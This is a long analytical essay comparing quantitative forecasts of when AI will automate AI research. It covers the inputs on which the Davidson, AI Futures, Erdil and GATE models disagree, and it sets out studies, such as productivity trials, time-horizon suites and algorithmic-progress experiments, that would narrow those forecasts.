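The required uplift hardly matters, unlike the required time horizon, and the main uncertainty is how much AI helps programmers now. The figure of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and the figure of 1.04 comes from a METR study. METR thinks 1.04 is too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part.

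Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence for the date, because he set the inputs before he saw the results. But he guessed all the inputs himself and already had a firm view of the answer, and the developers acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his own uplift inputs.

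The August dates are also not quite comparable with those from April. The developers now forecast what will happen if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without delays such as a government slowdown. They had previously implied that they allowed for such delays, although some had not. A forecaster who had allowed for them would get an earlier date under the new definition without changing any input. A correction to the code made the dates later, because the old version treated today's progress as if humans alone had produced it, which made an automated coder appear too close.

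## What do modelers really disagree about?

One way to find out which inputs explain the difference between two modelers' dates is to put one modeler's values into the other's model and see how much of the difference disappears. This changes each input by exactly as much as the two modelers disagree about it.

### Kokotajlo's settings in Davidson's model

When Davidson's model came out in 2023, Kokotajlo changed three of its settings to see whether it would reproduce the dates he already expected.

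| Input or result | Davidson | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement (FLOP) | 10^36 | 3 × 10^29 |
| Software returns (r) | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Effective FLOP gap | 10,000-fold | 100-fold |
| Date | 2040 (full automation) | Mid-2028 ("singularity") |

With his settings, AI does 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026. The result fitted a story he had written almost two years earlier about the coming years.

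Kokotajlo called the second and third changes optional and gave no date for the first alone, but the lower requirement probably accounts for nearly all of the difference. Crox later cut the requirement in the same model by 3.7 orders of magnitude, and that change alone moved the forecast eight years earlier. Kokotajlo cut it by 6.5 orders. Doubling the software returns adds only about 0.7 orders of magnitude of effective compute by mid-2028, not counting any help from AI. Narrowing the gap while keeping the requirement fixed moves the date later.

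The narrower gap does keep the model consistent with what AI could do at the time. With a requirement of 3 × 10^29 FLOP and Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude, a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough to automate nearly 10% of all tasks. Developers had completed a run of that size by 2023. With a gap of two orders of magnitude, automation doesn't start until about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

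Kokotajlo and Davidson both derived their compute requirements from Cotra's framework of comparisons with the brain, but their results differed by a factor of three million.

### Kokotajlo's settings and Lifland's

The AI Futures Model lets one forecaster's inputs be swapped for another's more cleanly, because two of its developers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, publish full sets of values. When a reader of AI Futures Project asked why their April 2026 forecasts differed, Lifland put two of his own values into Kokotajlo's version, one after the other.

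| Settings | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | June 2028 |
| With Lifland's doubling time (4.5 months instead of 4) | October 2028 |
| With Lifland's required horizon as well (125 years instead of 1) | December 2029 |
| All of Lifland's | November 2029 |

Two of the more than thirty inputs explain the whole 18-month difference between the two runs. The required horizon accounts for 14 of those months when the inputs are changed in this order. In the reverse order it would probably account for about 12, judging by the formula for shrinking doubling times, so it matters more than the other input in either order.

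Much of the gap between a horizon of 1 year and one of 125 years may come from different definitions. Lifland thinks Kokotajlo expects an automated coder to need less reliability, and that the two count time differently when many people work on a task in parallel. If so, they could agree about what an AI has to do and still use very different horizons as inputs.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's largest disagreement about the time from automated coder to superintelligence is how quickly AI's research taste improves. Kokotajlo sets this at 3.0 on the website's scale and Lifland at 2.1. Putting Lifland's value into Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens this stage from 1 year to 1.75 years. Lifland guesses that their biggest difference outside the model is Kokotajlo's intuition that progress in coding agents will lead to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028.

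### Kannegieter's five arguments for later dates

Trent Kannegieter, who reviewed Davidson's model in late 2023, accepted its feedback loop but gave five independent reasons to expect later dates. Only three of those reasons correspond to an input.

| Argument | Input it changes | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training data will get worse or harder to obtain | None | Years, by his estimate |
| Models of the 2020 type cannot reason abstractly | Training requirement | No figure |
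| Automation adds less to output than Davidson assumes | Output gained from automation, and therefore spending | About 3 months |
| Extra research effort is less productive | Parallelisation penalty (λ) | 5 years at Davidson's settings |
| China invades Taiwan and halts advanced chip production | None | 20 months if it happens |

The data argument covers several problems, including machine-written text filling the web, copyright lawsuits, and publishers withdrawing their work. Davidson agreed with its general direction, although he thought synthetic data might be better than random internet text. His model leaves out data, so a user who shares the worry can only approximate a data shortage by slowing software progress. The approximation is poor because a shortage might not matter at first and then almost stop progress.

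If no amount of computation can make a 2020-style model reason abstractly, the training requirement with 2020 algorithms is infinite. Kannegieter's evidence for such a limit included ARC, a set of visual puzzles on which the best AI system at the time scored 31% and people averaged 84%. Davidson replied that abstraction might come with scale, but conceded that full automation might need new algorithms, for example for memory. The ARC evidence is now out of date, since the ARC Prize Foundation reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version of the benchmark.

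Modelers disagree about how much automation raises output. If a trader earns a bank $150,000 on a salary of $100,000, the bank does better with a program that earns $140,000 and draws no salary, even though the program trades less well. Because firms can profit from automation that performs worse than people, automating half of all tasks might raise output only 1.5-fold, while Davidson assumes it at least doubles. A quarter less money is about 0.12 orders of magnitude, which delays full automation by about three months at two years per order of magnitude. This supports Davidson's reply that the assumption was too aggressive but probably mattered little, unless weaker growth also made investors slower to increase their spending on AI.

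The parallelisation penalty looks like the strongest of the five. Kannegieter cites an estimate from machine learning that ten researchers would need another 2,060 colleagues to double their impact, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.13. Lowering λ from the website's default of 0.7 to 0.1 moved full automation from 2040 to 2045. Kokotajlo made the same change and found a delay of three years with his own settings and two with Davidson's aggressive ones. The effect of a disagreement about λ therefore depends on the forecaster's other inputs.

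Even the smaller figures are probably too high, because the tests did not raise software returns to keep the model consistent with past progress. Davidson added that a severe penalty makes AI researchers more valuable in one respect, because a laboratory could avoid duplicated work by running fewer copies at ten times the speed. If λ is 0.1, using ten times as many researchers instead produces only 1.3 times as much useful work.

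Kannegieter quotes a forecast that puts the chance of an invasion of Taiwan by 2035 at 40%. If an invasion would cause a 20-month delay, the expected delay is eight months. Davidson's model has no setting for a sudden halt in chip production.

### Erdil, Davidson and the AI Futures developers

Epoch AI has no single position on timelines. Its March 2025 podcast *Disagreements on AGI Timelines* pairs Matthew Barnett with Ege Erdil, who have roughly the shortest and longest timelines on its staff. Erdil (2025) gives the fullest case for longer timelines in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. He puts his median for the automation of all remote work about 20 years away, and gives a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

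Erdil's timeline used to be even longer. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, his median estimate for automating 99% of remote jobs was 40 years, compared with 13 for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo. A later commenter judged that AI had progressed substantially faster than Erdil's median scenario, but that the points of disagreement had held up well.

The next table gives the main difference between each pair of positions.

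| Pair | Where they differ most | Evidence each relies on |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures developers and Erdil | Whether AI can greatly speed up AI research before it automates much of the economy | Coding horizons and reports from AI companies; revenue trends and shortages of chips and data |
| Davidson and Erdil | Whether training AI or running it takes the scarcer computation | Comparisons with the brain; AI revenue per chip |
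| AI Futures developers and Davidson | The training requirement, and how to model progress after automation | Coding horizons and research taste; the brain and trends in software efficiency |

Erdil and the AI Futures developers extrapolate revenue to almost the same year, but they disagree about whether growth will speed up or slow down along the way. AI Futures Project starts from about $20 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies, growing 4.1-fold a year, which reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Erdil starts from Nvidia's revenue and asks when it will reach $20 trillion, his estimate of the world's wages for remote work. Without a slowdown, that takes seven or eight years from 2025.

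Erdil expects growth to slow down, as it did for internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has at most quadrupled since 2000, after inflation. He also doubts that AI research can pull ahead of the rest of the economy, because a researcher's job is messy and he expects it to be about as hard to automate as other remote work, and because research also needs data and experiments. He gives about a 10% chance that within ten years algorithms improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles. He admits that his arguments on this point are "not very strong" and that if they fail, such an acceleration is about as likely as not.

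The AI Futures developers expect AI to take over coding first and then help automate the rest of AI research. Kokotajlo thinks scaled-up versions of current systems could do almost all of this work, even if they learn less efficiently than people do. Much of this dispute can be expressed as disagreement about two inputs, substitutability and the difficulty of research compared with other work. How to measure the second is less clear. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean tasks and messy real-world work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in the field.

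Nvidia's revenue growth has not slowed so far, but one year of growth is too little evidence to tell whether it will. Fortune reported in August 2026 that the company's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $96 billion. At that pace, it would reach Erdil's threshold in five or six years. It would take about 15 years on the path he finds most plausible, where the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling.

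Davidson's median of 2043 is only about two years earlier than Erdil's, but they reach those dates in different ways. Davidson expects a long wait and then a rapid change. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises his forecast as about three years from 20% to 100% automation, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. In his default settings, the wait comes from training the AI, and running it afterwards takes a trivial amount of compute.

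Erdil thinks running transformative AI will be the expensive part. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at longer tasks such as compiling a research report. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that human brains do well. So by default, he expects AI to overtake human work when the world's AI chips can match the computing power of all human brains. If present price trends continue, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times that much computing power 20 years from now.

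He also points out that annual AI revenue is only about $10,000 per chip equivalent to Nvidia's H100, close to world output per person, and that this figure has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because competition can pass most of the benefit of better AI to its users, keeping revenue per chip flat even as each chip does more work.

The strength of Erdil's objection about the compute needed to run AI depends on the training requirement. With Davidson's own settings, the chips that train the first fully capable AI could run 10 trillion copies of it. With Kokotajlo's training requirement and Davidson's figure for running compute, they could run only about 3 million, far fewer than the number of remote workers. The objection therefore has little force against Davidson's own settings and much more against the settings that give early dates.

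The AI Futures developers and Davidson now differ little on the date. The developers think coding horizons are now better evidence than the brain about what transformative AI requires, but they report that Davidson's model, with updated data, gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, close to their own forecasts.

Modelers still disagree about what happens after AI automates its own research. Forethought's study, which Davidson co-wrote, relies mainly on trends in software efficiency, and its median implies that progress speeds up. The AI Futures developers rely on research taste, and their median values imply that progress from taste alone slows down. Kokotajlo thinks that, at this stage, disputes about how to model takeoff matter more than evidence about the inputs.

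### When the disagreement is about the framework

Some critics of the AI 2027 forecast thought the same about forecasting in general. One wrote that checking basic assumptions was now more useful than refining ranges, because the assumptions largely determine the conclusion. Lifland replied that readers who doubt a software-driven explosion can change the inputs to reflect that, and that many of the forecast's simulations contained no such explosion. But he sympathised with objections to a framework, and said he felt somewhat the same way about other people's models, particularly GATE.

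Swapping an input between two models can fail to explain why their dates differ, as with GATE and Davidson's model. GATE requires 10^36.5 FLOP with 2025 algorithms, which is more demanding than Davidson's 10^36 with 2020 algorithms. Yet GATE's date is 2034, six years earlier than the 2040 from Davidson's website, so giving GATE Davidson's requirement would push the dates further apart. Much of the difference probably comes from the huge early investment by GATE's planner, which Davidson's model lacks. Software returns do not transfer well either, because AI does research directly in Davidson's model but not in GATE.

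A sensitivity test inside GATE therefore covers only the case where AI does no research, so it can't show how much software returns would matter if AI did research. An input that ranks low in one model may still matter in another.

The modelers' own forecasts show how much they think their models leave out. *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* notes that Erdil is the first author of the GATE paper, but his median is about ten years later than the date GATE gives with its median inputs. Barnett and Besiroglu's Direct Approach has a median of 2029. Barnett's timelines are among the shortest of any forecaster Epoch AI has had, while Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* puts Besiroglu's at 2045 or later.

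Modelers also disagree about how slowly AI will be adopted, which these models mostly cannot represent. Kannegieter argues that companies will keep people in charge of safety-critical work because they fear lawsuits, regulators and damage to their reputation. Davidson forecasts when full automation becomes practical, not when it happens, so someone can expect a long delay after that date without disagreeing with him about AI. Erdil's dates also depend on the milestone. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median for American growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060, at least ten years after his median for remote work.

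Forecasters can adjust their models' results to account for what the models omit, as Lifland did in December 2025. His adjustments moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085 but changed his median far less.

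## Which measurements would narrow the forecasts most?

A measurement is worth making if it is likely to narrow the range of dates. The input has to affect the date strongly, forecasters have to be unsure of it, and someone has to be able to carry out the study. If the date changes roughly in proportion to the input, the expected reduction in the date's variance is

(years per unit of the input)² × s² × s² / (s² + e²)

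Here s is the present uncertainty about the input and e is the study's error, both as standard deviations. The last factor is the share of the input's uncertainty that the study removes. A study with no error removes all of it, and one with an error twice the present uncertainty removes a fifth.

For example, suppose the training requirement is six orders of magnitude away, give or take two, and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, give or take 0.25. Each extra order of magnitude in the requirement adds a year to the forecast, and growth that is slower by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year adds about 0.6 years. The requirement contributes a standard deviation of 2 years to the date, and growth contributes 1.5. The combined standard deviation is 2.5 years, because the squares of the two add.

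| Study | Error | Remaining uncertainty about the date |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.5 years |
| Perfect study of growth | None | 2.0 years |
| Perfect study of the requirement | None | 1.5 years |
| Good study of growth | 0.125 orders a year | 2.1 years |
| Rough study of the requirement | 4 orders | 2.3 years |

The compute requirement affects the forecast more than growth does, but the study of growth would narrow the forecast more because it is more accurate. A study of the requirement would need an error below about 2.2 orders of magnitude to narrow the forecast more than the growth study would.

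*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies this reasoning to whether AI progress would keep accelerating if computation and the number of human researchers stopped growing. Learning exactly how fast AI is becoming more efficient at a fixed set of tasks would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer. Learning the other five inputs instead would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between that rate and the other inputs, so we would have to learn all six to remove it.

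The ranking can be quite different for forecasting a date. The paper converts time horizons into a share of research automated by assuming how research time divides between short and long tasks. In its central case, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work still left to people, with a range of 30% to 73%. Learning this percentage would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about an explosion, but it has a large effect on timing. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes 4.3 doublings in the central case and between 3.0 and 10.9 across the range. At four months per doubling, that is 17 months, with a range of 12 to 43. The 60% estimate comes from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite, which may not resemble a researcher's working week. An AI company could improve on it with little effort by asking its researchers to log their tasks and estimate how long each would take without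 AI.

### How fast are algorithms improving?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the part of AI's improvement that growth in training computation cannot explain, so any mistake about what computation contributes ends up in the measurement. Cunningham and colleagues compare this method to how economists estimate productivity.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. To estimate how much computation contributes, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation uses one training recipe. They attributed the remaining improvement to algorithms and estimated algorithmic progress at about 6-fold a year. However, Llama 3.1 gained less from extra computation than the earlier generations did, and the researchers do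 not know why. The estimate is 20-fold a year using Llama 3.1 alone, compared with 4-fold using Llama 2. Their full range is 1- to 50-fold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly developers reduce the computation needed to match an existing capability. For the paper, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, tracked the least computation used in any training run to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025. The computation needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold.

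Catching up is probably easier than advancing the frontier, because small models can be trained on the output of larger ones. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic also objected that the detailed results ranged from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year. Leaving out two models known for inefficient training lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

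Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 models to separate progress shared across the field from differences between developers. Shared progress was 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Differences between models can easily hide a yearly trend of this size, because some developers used computation up to 61 times as efficiently as others, and even models from the same developer commonly differed by a factor of 41.

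Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates, including an earlier one of 3-fold a year for the first stage of training. It gives a best guess of 10-fold a year. The next table shows what each rate implies for a requirement 12 orders of magnitude away if physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Years to cover 12 orders |
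|---|---|---|
| Earlier Epoch AI estimate | 3-fold | 11.6 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | About 3.5-fold | 10.9 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 9.0 (5.3 to 21.6) |
| Epoch AI author's guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 7.7 (5.3 to 14.0) |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 16- to 60-fold | 5.1 to 6.8 |

These differences matter much more to a forecaster who gets the compute requirement from an outside standard, such as the brain, than to one who extends the trend in time horizons. If horizons double every four months and algorithms turn out to have improved faster than we thought, each doubling must have taken more effective compute. The estimated requirement then rises in proportion to the estimated growth rate of effective compute, and the forecast date stays about the same. A forecaster extending the trend mainly needs to know how much past progress came from increased computation,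 because this determines how much a slowdown in spending would delay the date.

### What would a frontier-scale study have to do?

More data on released models may not settle the question, because the benefit of a better algorithm can depend on the size of the training run. Josephson puts the transformer's advantage at 10- to 50-fold at large scale. Multi-query attention, another well-known change, did not change the cost of training.

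In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and found that all of them together reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design, at several sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they attribute 88% of the gains they could explain (measured in orders of magnitude) to two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data.

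If the study is right, much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress came from spending more on computation, and that progress would slow if spending growth slowed. But the study's largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and its extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The total gain is 3,360-fold in one version of the study, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes 6,930-fold from it and Epoch AI quotes over 20,000-fold.

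In a better study, researchers would train models with an old recipe and a new one, each on old and new data, at a series of sizes. The comparison needs both kinds of data because an Epoch AI author suspects that better data explains much of the progress. The researchers would also need to include post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions, and test the models on useful tasks as well as on predicting text. They should then report how the gain changes with scale rather than give a single yearly rate.

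At the A100 rental price of $1 an hour, four such series would cost about $12 million if the largest runs used 10^24 FLOP, and about $1.2 billion if they used 10^26. Outside researchers could plausibly afford the smaller version, which would still extend the evidence by about six orders of magnitude, but only AI developers could afford the larger one. Developers may already have some of the results, since a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 has described many ideas that looked good in small models and failed in large ones. Publishing those results would cost developers little money, but they would lose a competitive advantage.

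Forecasts of what happens after automation need a different measurement, of how efficiently trained AI runs, because the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run depends on it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a main estimate that this efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8, based on falling prices for a small set of open models. An evaluator could measure it more directly by recording the least computation that any new model needs to complete a fixed set of research tasks.

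### How much AI research can AI already do?

Anthropic reported in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Staff sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the time people spend on it, and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals. People still supervise the work that Claude leads.

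OpenAI used a different standard that month in *Research acceleration*. It announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it, and Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI's milestone can't be used to confirm Anthropic's index, or the reverse, because the first is about the length of tasks and the second is about the share of the work. Both companies are also reporting on themselves and have commercial reasons to look advanced.

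Even an exact share would leave the effect on research speed uncertain. If AI fully automated 26% of research tasks, Davidson's formula would allow a speed-up from 1.35-fold to 2.5-fold. Researchers can measure the speed-up directly in a developer productivity trial by randomly choosing which tasks people may use AI for and comparing the results. The current estimates are 1.04-fold from METR's study and 4-fold from the survey of Anthropic's staff. In Kokotajlo's simplest calculation, the first puts the automated coder 44 months away and the second puts it 13 months away.

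This trial would be unusually valuable because the disagreement it addresses shifts the forecast by 31 months. AI companies could run it on their own staff and randomise who gets a new model first. Nobody would then have to work without AI, which would avoid most of METR's difficulty in recruiting people who expected AI to help. The companies should count completed research results, because people can write much more code without learning anything faster.

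In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies and independent organisations also track how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of labour. The spending share would also help with substitutability, because the effect of a bottleneck depends on that share. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to use standard measures, but they warn that no company has much reason to go first, because sharing the figures could help competitors or attract regulators. They therefore suggest joint commitments or agreements arranged by governments.

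METR's time horizons are a useful check because they come from outside the AI companies. Their main weakness now is that the tasks are too short. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite, and it had already put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The trend below 16 hours is also uncertain. Since 2023, horizons have doubled every 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. Going from one hour to one working year requires 11 doublings, which would take 3.2 years at the fast end of that interval and 4.8 years at the slow end.

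Longer tasks would extend the measurements, but people have to complete them first so that METR knows how long they take. Three attempts at each of 20 month-long tasks would take about 10,000 working hours. For year-long tasks, the total would be 120,000 hours, and the results would take at least a year to arrive. Horizons would grow eightfold in a year if they keep doubling every four months. A suite of tasks lasting between a week and a month seems to be the most that METR could build in time to be useful.

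### Giving researchers different computation budgets

Existing estimates of substitutability rely on AI companies' past spending and range from almost no substitution to easy substitution. An experiment could measure it directly by giving teams the same problem, such as reducing the computation needed to train a model to a given standard, and randomly assigning their computation budgets.

Such an experiment could imitate automation by cutting a team's computation, without adding thousands of researchers. In the constant-elasticity function, a team with a hundredth of its usual computation has the same shortage of computation per researcher as a laboratory whose workforce has grown a hundredfold. The next table shows a team's research output on a reduced computation budget as a proportion of its output on a full budget, assuming labour and computation have equal shares.

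| Computation budget | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 71% | 70% | 69% | 67% |
| A tenth | 32% | 28% | 23% | 18% |
| A hundredth | 10% | 6% | 3.3% | 2% |

Halving the budget would provide almost no information about ρ, because the differences between teams would be much larger than the effect. The budgets would probably have to differ by a factor of a hundred to distinguish a ρ of 0 from −0.2. Small changes are still useful for estimating computation's share.

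The experimenters would need to give teams time to adapt, and to retest each discovery in a larger training run. They could also repeat the experiment far more times with AI agents, although agents may cope with a shortage differently from people. The results would matter most for forecasting the pace of progress after automation, because substitutability affects the date of automation much less.

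### Why can forecasters measure the requirement only indirectly?

Until someone builds the system, researchers can only measure how the automated share rises with effective compute and extrapolate, which works poorly at first.

Suppose the share of research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The share is 10% today and 20% after another half an order of magnitude of effective compute. Reaching 99% on this curve would take a further 3.7 orders of magnitude. The next table shows how this estimate changes if the second measurement is wrong by three percentage points, and compares that with waiting until AI can do half the tasks.

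| Share at the second measurement | Further orders needed if the true share is 3 points lower | If the measurement is right | If the true share is 3 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The same small error leaves a range of 2.2 orders of magnitude at the earlier stage but only 0.5 at the later one. The best evidence about the requirement will therefore come when there is less time to use it.

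Anthropic's index shows how extrapolating from two early measurements could mislead. The share of work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, during which effective compute would normally grow by about half an order of magnitude. Davidson allows two orders of magnitude for going from 1% to 20% automation. An S-shaped curve from 1% to 26% would reach 99% in another ten months, but this projection is unreliable because some of the jump may reflect a single new model or staff becoming more willing to delegate, and because work that Claude leads under supervision is not fully automated.

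The hardest tasks may also follow a different curve from the easy ones, as in Schneider-Joseph's image of a tide rising over a landscape. Plotting separate curves for coding, running experiments and choosing what to study would help show whether they do. If one kind of work barely changes while effective compute grows tenfold, the gap is probably wider than the average would indicate. Anthropic could make these curves possible by publishing its ratings for all 378 categories and letting outsiders check a sample.

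The productivity trial looks like the best use of money for forecasting the date of automation, because current figures differ so much and the trial needs no new training runs. Studies of efficiency and substitutability are more useful for forecasting how fast progress will be afterwards.

| Input | Best present evidence | Uncertainty | Study that would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress in training | Ho and colleagues: 6-fold a year | 1- to 50-fold | Train old and new recipes on old and new data, up to at least 10^24 FLOP |
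| Efficiency of running AI | Prices of open models: 3.2-fold a year | 1.5- to 6.8-fold | Record the least computation needed for a fixed set of research tasks |
| Present speed-up from AI | METR's study and a survey of Anthropic's staff | 1.04- to 4-fold | Randomise early access to new models inside AI companies |
| Share of AI research automated | Anthropic's index: 26% in August 2026 | Unknown, because the company rates itself and publishes only totals | Publish the ratings by task and let outsiders check them |
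| Growth of time horizons | METR: doubling every 131 days since 2023 | 107 to 161 days, with no reliable values above 16 hours | Add tasks that take people a week to a month |
| Substitutability | AI companies' past spending | From almost none to easy substitution | Assign computation budgets at random, up to a hundredfold apart |
| Training requirement | Present automation and an assumed gap | Several orders of magnitude | Track automation against effective compute for each kind of research task |
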